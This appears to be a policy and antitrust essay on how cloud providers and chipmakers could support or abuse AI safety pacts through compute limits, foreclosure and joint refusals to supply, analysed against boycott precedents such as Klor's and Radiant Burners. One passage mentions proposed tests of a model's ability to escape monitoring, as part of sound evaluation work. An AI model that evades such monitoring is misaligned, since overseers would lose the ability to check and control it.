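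The second premise doesn't hold for developers that supply their own computing power. Google trains Gemini on chips of its own design in its own data centers, so no outside cloud provider has billing records for that training. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to the computing a company uses internally as to the computing it sells, which works if a government enforces them. Under a private agreement, one part of Google would be reporting on another, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have little reason to trust the count. TSMC, which fabricates Google's chips, could tell them only how many it has made.

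How well the third premise holds depends on what the agreement limits. To enforce a cap on one model, a cloud provider has to distinguish that model's training from everything else the customer runs, and Heim and colleagues list evasion of such checks as an unsolved problem. To enforce a cap on a developer's total compute each quarter, the provider only has to count how much the developer uses. However, that cap would also restrict the compute that serves paying customers, and a court would more easily see that as an ordinary cut in output. A cloud provider can withhold compute at any time by switching off an account, while a chipmaker can refuse the next order but can't take back chips it has already delivered.

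The fourth premise is the weakest, because developers do not have to inspect each other if they all admit the same auditor. Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said it planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. One evaluator, the nonprofit METR, has already examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An auditor can therefore examine a developer without passing on its secrets, though competitors then have to take much of the result on trust.

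Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because developers would have strong reasons to cheat. They list outside compute among the loopholes and estimate that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6 percent. Suppliers' records would help, but a developer can instruct its cloud provider to send its bills to the auditor. This requires only a vertical agreement, which carries little antitrust risk. It fails if the developer conceals a provider, since the auditor would not know whom to ask.

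Developers that cooperate with an auditor need only limited help from suppliers, but suppliers are hard to replace when a developer cheats or has never signed the agreement. Even then, suppliers may not need an antitrust exemption, because they can do much of what a compute limit requires without any agreement with their competitors.

### Four functions of a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to banks, which governments already require to keep records, verify identities and stop illicit payments. They assign four functions to "compute providers", a term that includes companies running large data centers for their own use.

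| Function | What the provider does | Technical feasibility in 2024 | Can one provider do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunistic attackers, not against persistent experts | Yes |
| Record keeping | Keeps data on customers and their use of compute | High, and already common | Yes, for its own customers |
| Verification | Checks who the customer is, what type of job is running and how much compute it uses | Likely for large jobs; code and training data remain out of view | Yes, for its own customers |
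| Enforcement | Reduces or cuts off a customer's compute | High for a whole account, not yet possible for a particular model | Yes, but the customer can go elsewhere |

Security raises the fewest antitrust questions. A provider that guards its data centers well protects its customers' models whatever its competitors do, and it has a commercial reason to do so. However, its guards and firewalls are of little use if the developer's own staff are careless with passwords.

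Records and checks are more complicated when a developer uses several clouds. Each provider can measure its own part of a run, but somebody has to add up the parts, or a developer could stay under every provider's threshold by splitting the work. Heim and colleagues therefore consider common reporting methods crucial. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google exchanged the figures directly, each would learn how much its competitors were selling to their largest customers, the kind of information antitrust lawyers tell competitors not to share. The providers can avoid this by reporting separately to a government agency or an auditor, who adds up the figures. They would still have to agree on a unit, since an hour on an old chip provides much less computation than an hour on a new one, but that is a modest form of cooperation. Customer screening is similar, since each provider can check its own customers.

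Enforcement works only if cloud providers act together. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse to supply computing power for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Milder steps include slowing the customer's access, reducing its allocation or fining it. A provider could write such conditions into its terms of service without waiting for a law. But if Microsoft turned away a developer that wanted 32,000 chips, Amazon or Oracle would have a strong incentive to take the contract. The refusal would slow the developer down only if nearly every large provider did the same.

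A government can produce that result by ordering each provider to refuse. The providers then do not need to agree among themselves, and their antitrust risk is small. If they instead promise each other to refuse, the developer can sue them for a group boycott. So enforcement is the only one of the four functions that requires an agreement between competitors, and only when no government has given the order.

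The paper is therefore weaker support for an exemption than it may appear. Heim and colleagues argued for legal obligations on providers to support government regulation of AI developers. They expected little effect on competition because the rules would apply only to very large customers and the providers able to serve them. They left the antitrust analysis to others. Their expectation was about government rules and may not hold for rules that Microsoft, Amazon and Google might write for their customers, some of whom are also their competitors.

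### Whether compute tracks danger

This effort is worthwhile only if a limit on compute holds back dangerous models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that compute is a poorer guide than many people had assumed (Kaplan 2026). He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that developers individually adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

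Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A cloud provider watching for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have flagged any of these models.

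Kaplan's other figures show how much a developer can gain after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different text and the evaluation settings varied. They are still evidence against any limit that covers only pretraining. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

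Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the higher threshold would miss some capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. In the worked example, a run would reach the lower threshold with about 3,200 chips over 90 days. Many more companies can afford that, so suppliers would have to watch more customers, and the smaller runs would be easier to hide.

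David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and favor better-funded ones. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure showed this estimate was far too high for most of the year's Claude models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. That answers part of Sacks's objection, but the same paperwork would still cost a small developer more relative to its income.

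Compute still matters. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, a compute limit could still delay them. Research on better algorithms also needs chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that some innovations require training large models, while others take few operations but need many chips for testing. A cap on a developer's total compute would therefore slow some research that a cap on the size of a single run would not affect.

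At any given time, a developer that uses more compute with the same methods will usually get a more capable model. But compute is a poor measure of danger across different developers or over several years, so a compute limit would need frequent revision. If developers and suppliers made the revisions themselves, they would have to meet repeatedly to decide how much everyone could use, and each meeting would give an antitrust plaintiff new evidence.

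Anthropic would rather rely on measures that suppliers such as Nvidia and Amazon cannot observe through sales records or electricity use. Kaplan proposed combining tests of a model's final capabilities with tests of its ability to escape monitoring and an estimate of how much of the work on new systems AI does itself. Outside evaluators with access to the developer's internal processes would take part. If a developer refuses to let them in, chips and electricity are among the few things that outsiders can measure. Suppliers therefore add most when the target is a non-signatory, which is also when their cooperation most resembles a boycott.

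### Nvidia and the White House accord

One AI safety agreement already includes a major chipmaker. On September 29, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor them for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check their controls, hire an independent auditor and assign oversight to a board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates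 no new regulatory requirements.

None of the commitments Mascellino describes concerns chip sales. They set no compute limit and don't require Nvidia to count or withhold anything, so Huang's signature is weak evidence that the White House wants suppliers to enforce safety rules.

Mascellino's account of the two-page accord also mentions no antitrust protection, and the president could not have granted an exemption without Congress. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. Those meetings bring Nvidia together with its customers and with Google, a competitor in chip design. Discussing how to test models carries little legal risk, but if the companies discussed which developers should get fewer chips, they would have no protection beyond ordinary antitrust law.

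## How suppliers could shut out rival AI developers

Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or a market they need to compete. A cloud provider could foreclose an AI developer by refusing to rent it chips, or by dropping its models from the online marketplace where business customers buy them. Economists distinguish the ability to foreclose from the incentive to do so. A supplier has the ability if the developer cannot quickly get the same thing elsewhere, and the incentive if it would earn more by refusing than by selling.

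A company that only sells compute usually has no incentive to shut out a developer, because it would lose a customer and gain nothing when that customer's rivals grow. A supplier has that incentive when it owns all or part of a competing developer. A safety agreement would then give it a respectable reason to withhold chips from a rival, since it could say that the rival had failed customer screening or exceeded a compute limit.

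### What the suppliers own

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, two of its cloud providers owned more than a quarter of it. The company's filing projected stakes of 14.7 percent for Amazon and 13.7 percent for Google, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) valued the two stakes at more than $300 billion. Amazon also has notes that it could convert into more shares, which would raise its stake to 23.8 percent (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). A contract caps Google's stake at 15 percent (Fortune, 2026).

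These stakes carry almost no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. That limits what Amazon can make Anthropic do. But Amazon could shut out one of Anthropic's rivals without Anthropic's cooperation, by withholding its own chips from that rival, and profit as its shares in Anthropic rose.

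Anthropic also spends heavily with its investors. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). In its S-1 filing, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

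The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron, along with an affiliate of TSMC, joined Google and Microsoft in agreeing to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock in Anthropic alongside its listing. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion, or about 1 percent of Anthropic. A year earlier, Nvidia had pledged to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

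Microsoft's larger holding is in OpenAI. It owned roughly 27 percent after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, though new share issues may have since reduced that figure.

### The FTC's study of the partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The companies had not been required to report the deals for merger review. Weber and Levesque's *Cloud service-AI partnerships* explains that Amazon and Google had bought convertible notes, a form of debt that requires no filing until it turns into shares, and that Microsoft's investment did not amount to control.

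FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud. Several contracts restricted how the developer could work with other clouds, and at least one effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model on its own service before the model was on the partner's cloud. Switching clouds can also take a long time. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

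The study has less evidence about developers outside the partnerships. One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts. This is equally consistent with foreclosure and with a provider that had too few chips and gave them to customers who would sign for years. The staff warned that a cloud provider might consider limiting access for developers other than its partner, but did not find that any provider had done so.

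Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted to publish the study but dissented from its chapter on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), he objected that a quick look at three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

Ferguson raised a similar worry as FTC chair in August 2026. At a conference in Aspen, he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the main risks were in chips, energy and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He feared that monopolies in those inputs could squeeze developers, or that a company could buy control of a chokepoint, but he gave no example of either. If he is right, an exemption that covers suppliers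 would apply in the part of the industry where competition is most at risk.

### When refusing a customer pays

Suppose a cloud provider owns 30 percent of developer A and rents chips to A's competitor, developer B. It earns a margin of $60 million on B's business. If it refuses to supply B, B loses $500 million of profit, and some of that moves to A as customers switch. The provider's share of A's gain has to exceed the margin it gives up:

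0.3 × (share of B's lost profit that moves to A) × $500 million > $60 million

Refusal is therefore profitable if more than 40 percent of B's lost profit moves to A (60 / (0.3 × 500)). If half of it moves, the provider gains $75 million, for a net gain of $15 million. If a third moves, it gains $50 million, for a net loss of $10 million.

The table keeps the invented margin and profit but uses the real stakes.

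| Supplier's share of the competing developer | Most it can gain | Share of B's lost profit that must move |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% (Nvidia's November purchase of Anthropic stock) | $5 million | Refusal never pays |
| 13.7% (Google in Anthropic) | $68.5 million | 88% |
| 14.7% (Amazon in Anthropic) | $73.5 million | 82% |
| 23.8% (Amazon, if it converts its notes) | $119 million | 50% |
| 27% (Microsoft in OpenAI, October 2025) | $135 million | 44% |
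| 100% (Google and its own Gemini) | $500 million | 12% |

The last row suggests that suppliers' stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI are a smaller problem than the suppliers' own models. Google keeps all of Gemini's gains, so it needs only a small shift of customers to Gemini to profit from shutting out rivals. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models.

A supplier's stake in a developer can even protect that developer from being cut off. If Google refused to supply Anthropic, it would lose the $60 million margin and also 13.7 percent of Anthropic's lost profit, another $68.5 million. Gemini would have to gain about 26 percent of that lost profit for Google to break even, compared with 12 percent if Google owned no shares. The most exposed developers are those that rent all their chips and have no cloud provider among their investors.

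A chip shortage changes the result more than any of these stakes does. If the provider can immediately rent B's chips to someone else at the same price, it gives up almost no margin, and almost any movement of customers makes refusal profitable. In the original example, recovering 95 percent of the margin would reduce the loss to $3 million and the threshold to 2 percent. One provider told the FTC that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

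The shortage also makes it harder for B to find chips elsewhere. If B could find replacements within weeks and lost only $50 million, the provider's 30 percent stake could bring in at most $15 million, below the $60 million margin. In late 2023, when developers reported waiting months for AI chips on the major clouds, B would have lost much more.

The example leaves out some gains and costs to the provider. Developer A would need more compute to serve its new customers and might rent it from the same provider, which would add to the gain. Other customers might leave a provider that had cut off one of their competitors, which would add to the cost. The provider's stake may also rise in value through the share price long before the gain shows up in profit. A 1 percent rise in Anthropic's value would add more than $1 billion to Amazon's holding, although a large frontier developer would also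 bring a cloud provider far more than $60 million.

### Foreclosure without a refusal

A supplier can hold back a rival developer by delaying its order instead of refusing it. Suppose developer B orders 32,000 chips for March, but the provider rents them to developer A first and delivers them to B in June. The provider loses no margin, and A may release its next model before B does. B would struggle to prove that the provider caused the delay, because chips often arrive late. Suppliers are therefore more likely to foreclose rivals through delay than through refusal.

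Safety conditions can raise a rival's costs in the same way. An audit requirement that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2 percent of revenue from a developer with $10 billion in sales, and 20 percent from one with $100 million. If the affiliated developer helped write the conditions, it probably meets them already. The audits might keep small competitors out even if the provider sincerely believes they reduce risk, and even if they do.

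A provider that screens its customers also learns what they are planning. Before approving a large training run, it might ask how many chips the developer needs, when the run starts and what the model is for. If the answers reach the provider's own model team, or a developer it has invested in, a competitor learns roughly when to expect the customer's next model.

The FTC study gives some reason to expect this. At least one cloud provider saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Those partners had agreed to share information in return for money and chips, but providers that screen customers would collect it from developers that had received neither. The Schiff-Banks bill would require controls on information that companies receive under its exemption. But a provider that screens customers under its ordinary contracts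 doesn't need the exemption, so the customer would have to negotiate its own protection.

Cloud providers also control a route to customers. EconoTimes reported that their marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A provider that dropped a developer's models for failing a safety check would cut off sales through its marketplace, even if the developer trained the models on someone else's chips.

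### Bryant v. Microsoft

Eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging foreclosure of this kind. The *Class Action Complaint* (2025), by their lawyers Yavar Bathaee, Brian Dunne and colleagues, alleges that Microsoft used its exclusive contract to deprive OpenAI of compute while preparing its own Copilot products. It also alleges that the prices OpenAI charged software developers immediately fell by as much as 80 percent when Microsoft relaxed the restriction in June 2025 and OpenAI bought compute from Google.

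The timing helps the plaintiffs, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft's restriction had kept prices high. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had started a price war months earlier, and more efficient software also lowers the cost of running a model. Subscribers who left in 2024 had paid about $20 a month, and those still subscribing in October 2025 were paying about the same, so the plaintiffs' case depends largely on showing that they got a worse product for the money. Microsoft also had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, so holding OpenAI back would have cost Microsoft money.

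Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the case in December 2025, calling it devoid of fact and economic sense, and argued that the subscribers had agreed to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both dismissal and arbitration in January, according to Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. The judge dismissed the antitrust claim in September 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. A ruling on a complaint decides whether the allegations would break the law if true, so this one leaves open whether Microsoft limited OpenAI's compute to help Copilot.

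A July order could lead a court to consider Elon Musk's broader antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

### The case that suppliers will sell to everyone

Suppliers can reply that they make more money by selling to every developer, and much of their behavior supports this claim. Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia's stake in Anthropic is too small to justify losing a customer, and a developer that Nvidia refused to supply might switch to Google's chips for good. Anthropic has committed to spend an average of $11 billion a year with Amazon. If Amazon keeps a fifth of that as margin, refusing Anthropic would cost it $2.2 billion a year.

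This argument is a strong answer to the fear that a supplier will cut off a large customer. It is weaker for a small developer during a shortage, because the supplier can immediately sell to someone else. It is weaker still when the supplier only delays delivery, which may cost it nothing.

Delivery records would be the best evidence of whether a cloud provider is shutting out rival developers. If it is only allocating scarce chips to its most valuable customers, developers that placed similar orders on similar terms should wait about equally long, whoever owns them. If it is shutting out rivals, unaffiliated developers should wait longer, and the gap should widen when chips are scarce. The FTC could demand these records, as it demanded the partnership documents, but it would also have to question developers outside the partnerships.

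Outages could help measure how many customers would switch developers. When a developer's service fails for a day, usage data from its competitors show where its customers go. If most of those who leave Gemini try ChatGPT, for example, Amazon would gain little through its Anthropic stake by holding Gemini back. A short outage is an imperfect guide, because business customers who would switch after months of poor service may wait out a one-day failure.

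Internal documents matter too, since public accounts can mislead. One cloud provider said publicly that its investment and its partner's promise to spend on its cloud were separate deals, but documents in the FTC study suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked. If Amazon converts its convertible notes and its stake in Anthropic rises from 14.7 to 23.8 percent, investigators could also check whether competing developers start to wait longer for Amazon's chips.

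## Joint refusals to sell computing power to developers that have not signed

A cloud provider that refuses on its own to rent chips to a developer usually breaks no antitrust law, but three providers that agree to refuse have formed a group boycott. Theodore St. Antoine's *Boycott* quotes a 1914 Supreme Court case about lumber dealers for the principle that an act that is harmless when one firm does it may become a public wrong when many do it together.

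The likely target of such a refusal is a developer that has not joined a given safety agreement. Courts have never ruled on a boycott of an AI developer, but they have ruled on boycotts involving a shop, the dress trade and a gas heater. In the heater case, the defendants said they were protecting the public, as companies refusing to sell computing power might.

### When a boycott is illegal per se

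In *Klor's, Inc. v. Broadway-Hale Stores, Inc.* (1959), the Supreme Court held that group boycotts are among the restraints that the law forbids by their nature, even if the victim is "just one merchant". Klor's, a San Francisco appliance shop, alleged that Broadway-Hale, a department store chain with a branch next door, had used its buying power to make ten manufacturers and their distributors stop selling to Klor's, or sell only on much worse terms. The defendants did not dispute this, but argued that it was a private quarrel that did not harm the public, since hundreds of other shops in the area sold appliances. The Court rejected this defense because a monopoly can grow by eliminating small firms one at a time.

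Read literally, *Klor's* would condemn almost any joint refusal to deal. The Court narrowed the rule in 1985, in a case about a purchasing cooperative of roughly 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest. The cooperative had expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without notice, reasons or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same wholesale price but lost its yearly rebate, which had been about $10,000. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule. It said that the boycotts it had condemned in that way were generally efforts to disadvantage competitors, and often had these traits:

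- The boycott cut off a supply, facility or market that the victim needed in order to compete.
- The boycotting firms held a dominant position in the market.
- The firms had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient or competitive.

A boycott can be illegal per se without all three. But a company expelled from a buying cooperative must at least show that the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Pacific had not tried to show either.

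A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court considered a group of dentists who had agreed not to send patients' x-rays to insurers, who wanted them to check whether treatments were necessary. The Court said that the per se rule had generally been limited to cases where powerful firms boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. The dentists were not doing that, so the Court applied the rule of reason. The dentists still lost, because they had jointly withheld a service that customers wanted and the FTC had evidence of actual harm, which made a detailed study of the market unnecessary. The Court also rejected their argument that insurers who relied on x-rays alone would endanger the quality of care.

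The latest of these decisions, *NYNEX Corp. v. Discon, Inc.* (1998), limited the per se rule for boycotts to horizontal agreements among direct competitors. A telephone company's purchasing arm had replaced one contractor with another, allegedly as part of a scheme to overcharge customers and deceive regulators. The Court accepted that consumers had been hurt, but the contractor had to prove harm to competition itself because only a single buyer had switched suppliers. If one cloud provider promised one developer not to supply one of the developer's competitors, that vertical agreement would also fall under the rule of reason.

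### The seal of approval

Radiant Burners, a small company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. It twice submitted the burner to the American Gas Association, which gave a seal of approval to gas appliances that passed its tests. The association refused the seal both times. Radiant sued the association and ten of its members: six makers of gas burners, two pipeline companies and two utilities that distributed gas in northern Illinois. It alleged that the utilities would not supply gas for burners without the seal.

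According to Radiant Burners' *Petitioner's Brief on the Merits* (1960), representatives of competing manufacturers sat on the committee that awarded the seal. Radiant said in the brief that its design could not explode, unlike the metal burners on the market, and used half as much gas. It also said that dealers who handled unapproved products risked losing their certification as competent installers. In its 1958 complaint, Radiant alleged that practically every gas utility in the country belonged to the association.

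The defendants won in the lower courts. The appeals court agreed with them that Radiant had alleged no harm to the public. Peoples Gas' *Brief for Respondents* (1960) pointed out that hundreds of manufacturers in at least thirty states made the same kind of equipment, and that sales were growing fast. It argued that if excluding one company were enough to prove a violation, courts would have to strike down countless ordinary business dealings that happen to hurt somebody.

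The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 1961 in a short unsigned opinion, *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* Relying on *Klor's*, it reasoned that Radiant could not sell its burners, "whatever may be their virtues", if customers could not get gas to run them. A conspiracy to refuse the gas was therefore illegal whether or not other manufacturers thrived. The Court ruled only on the complaint, assuming that Radiant's allegations were true, and sent the case back. It did not find that the burner was safe or that a conspiracy existed.

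The roles carry over to AI fairly closely. Computing power corresponds to gas, the cloud providers to the utilities, membership in a safety pact to the seal, and the signatory developers to the six burner makers. A refusal would affect an AI developer more directly than it affected Radiant, because the developer buys computing power itself, while Radiant's customers bought the gas. But the utilities had legal monopolies in their territories, and a developer may be able to buy from another cloud provider.

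If Radiant's account was right, a safety seal had kept its safer ceramic design off the market. Tests written around existing products can penalize an unfamiliar one even when everyone acts in good faith, and a safety pact's tests could do the same to a developer with a new training method.

### Private rules and shared inputs

Radiant's lawyers relied on two decisions from the 1940s. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers and textile makers had agreed not to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The Guild audited its members, fined violators, and ran its own tribunals to decide which dresses were copies. It wanted to offer evidence that the boycott was a reasonable defense against piracy. The Court held that such evidence was as irrelevant as evidence that a fixed price was reasonable, and compared the Guild to an "extra-governmental agency" that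 had taken over the work of the legislature.

A safety pact with auditors, penalties and a common refusal to supply outsiders would look much like the Guild. Its members probably couldn't defend it by arguing that they were preventing catastrophes rather than protecting dress sales, because the Court refused to weigh the Guild's purpose at all. In *Professional Engineers*, the Court later rejected public safety as a justification under the rule of reason too.

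Newspapers in the Associated Press pooled their news. Their bylaws barred members from selling it to outsiders and made it hard for a newspaper to join if it competed with an existing member. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held these bylaws illegal, even though other news agencies existed and outsiders could still publish. The association could keep choosing its members, but it could not consider whether an applicant competed with one of them.

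Judging by *Associated Press*, an AI pact that admits every developer that passes the same published tests is easier to defend than one that lets signatories vote on whether to admit a competitor. The case is less useful for the compute itself, because the newspapers had created their news service together, while each cloud provider owns its own chips and would normally compete to rent them out.

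### The refused developer under five sets of facts

Suppose several frontier developers sign a safety pact that includes outside testing and a compute limit. Three cloud providers and a leading chipmaker then agree that together they will supply no more than 5,000 chips to any developer outside the pact. A committee of signatory developers decides who is in good standing. A new developer refuses to sign, and the suppliers turn down its order for 32,000 chips.

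The developer could have finished a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days with 32,000 chips, but would need about 19 months with 5,000. It sues for damages and an injunction. If it proved that the refusal cost it $500 million in profit, the award would be triple that amount, or $1.5 billion.

The first row of the table keeps these facts. Each of the others changes one of them.

| Facts | Closest precedent | Likely test | Developer's chances |
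|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory developers help decide | *Radiant Burners* | Per se rule | Strong |
| Only suppliers decide, and none of them trains competing models | *Indiana Dentists* | Rule of reason | Fair, better with proof of actual harm |
| An independent body certifies developers | *Radiant Burners*, with a different certifier | Unsettled | Weaker, but still substantial |
| The refused developer can appeal | *Northwest Stationers* | Per se rule | Almost unchanged |
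| The developer can get equivalent chips elsewhere | *Northwest Stationers* | Rule of reason | Weak |

**If signatory developers help decide**, the refusal has all the traits named in *Northwest Stationers*. It denies a competitor an input that it needs, the suppliers are dominant, and the justification is safety rather than efficiency. Most of the conspirators are suppliers, but that makes no difference, since *Klor's* involved manufacturers, distributors and a single retailer. The 5,000 chips would not save the agreement either. *Northwest Stationers* noted in passing that dealing with a competitor on unequal terms might justify the per se rule if it caused a severe disadvantage, and 19 months against three would probably qualify.

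The defendants' best argument would be that their arrangement is new. Felstead points out that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements with which they have little experience. But a judge could answer that the Supreme Court considered a similar one in 1961, when an industry group had withheld an essential input from an uncertified product.

If the suppliers decide alone, without the committee, the refusal looks more like the dentists' agreement. Competing sellers have jointly denied a customer something it wants, but they aren't trying to weaken one of their own competitors. The developer would still have a good case. It could show a large, direct injury, and the suppliers could not defend the refusal by arguing that its models are dangerous, just as the dentists could not defend theirs by citing quality of care. The suppliers would need to show a benefit to competition,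 perhaps that their other customers value a cloud that keeps out reckless users. The developer would reply that each provider could offer such a cloud by itself.

The developer might also describe the agreement as a joint cut in output, which would make the per se rule apply again. That description fits poorly if the suppliers rent the same chips to other customers, as they could during a shortage.

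These facts are hard to find among the largest clouds, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all train their own models. If any of the three joined the agreement, the developer would argue that a direct competitor had helped to exclude it, and the case would look more like *Radiant Burners*. An agreement among clouds that only rent out chips would be legally safer, but those companies control less of the supply.

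**An independent body certifies.** An outside organization that applies published tests and takes no money from the signatories could replace the committee. This would remove the allegation that competitors influenced the tests and help the suppliers argue for the rule of reason, as with the common auditor in a coordinated pause.

Whether fair certification would be enough to protect the suppliers depends on why the gas companies lost. The Court repeated Radiant's complaint about biased tests but based its reasoning on the agreement to refuse gas. If that agreement was the violation, a fairer certifier would not make it lawful. Later cases ask whether the defendants were trying to disadvantage a competitor, which gives judges a reason to be more lenient, since honest certification is evidence that they were not. The suppliers would be safer still if they made no promises to each other and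 each decided separately whether to require the certificate.

Letting the developer appeal to a panel may be good policy, but it does little under antitrust law. *Northwest Stationers* held that procedural safeguards cannot rescue a boycott that is illegal per se, and that a lack of procedure does not make a lawful refusal illegal. The Fashion Guild gave accused shops a private tribunal, and its boycott was still unlawful. Under the rule of reason, written reasons from an appeal could be evidence for either side. They would show whether the committee applied its own tests, and a judge might infer a hostile motive if they did not fit the decision.

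**Equivalent chips are available elsewhere.** This change helps the suppliers most. If a fourth cloud can deliver 32,000 chips within weeks at a similar price, the group does not control access to anything essential. The developer would probably have to proceed under the rule of reason, where it would struggle to show much harm. The test is whether the refused developer itself can find another source, not how many other AI developers remain in business. *Klor's* and *Radiant Burners* both rejected the defense that other sellers remained, because their existence does not help the one that has been cut off.

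The fourth cloud, however, probably buys its chips from the chipmaker that joined the agreement. If the chipmaker threatened to stop supplying any cloud that served the developer, the developer would lose its alternative and the suppliers would lose their advantage in court. *NYNEX* described the Fashion Guild's conduct as a group boycott "in the strongest sense" because the Guild threatened third parties to injure its members' competitors. A chipmaker that pressured a cloud on behalf of the signatory developers would be doing much the same.

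Suppliers' legal position is strongest when the developer they refuse can still get computing power elsewhere, but that is also when the refusal does least to slow the developer down. The developer would buy from a cloud provider that had not joined the refusal and train its model on schedule.

### Whether a pact can hold without exclusion

Supporters of such refusals argue that a safety pact would collapse without them. Felstead cites Amanda Askell and colleagues' *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in which every developer would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by defecting.

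Suppose three signatories each give up $1 billion in profit by delaying their models for six months. A fourth developer stays out, releases its model on time, and takes another $1 billion from each. A signatory willing to lose $1 billion for safety might not be willing to lose $2 billion, and once one leaves, the others lose more. If the fourth developer can't get the chips to train its model, it has nothing to gain by staying out.

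This reasoning is sound for a compute limit or a long pause. It is weaker for joint testing or incident reports, which require little from participants and give an outsider no great advantage. Even for a pause, developers can protect themselves by making their own slowdown conditional on everyone else's, as Anthropic did in June. A holdout then can't exploit the companies that paused, but it can prevent a pause from starting, in which case everyone keeps building and the danger remains.

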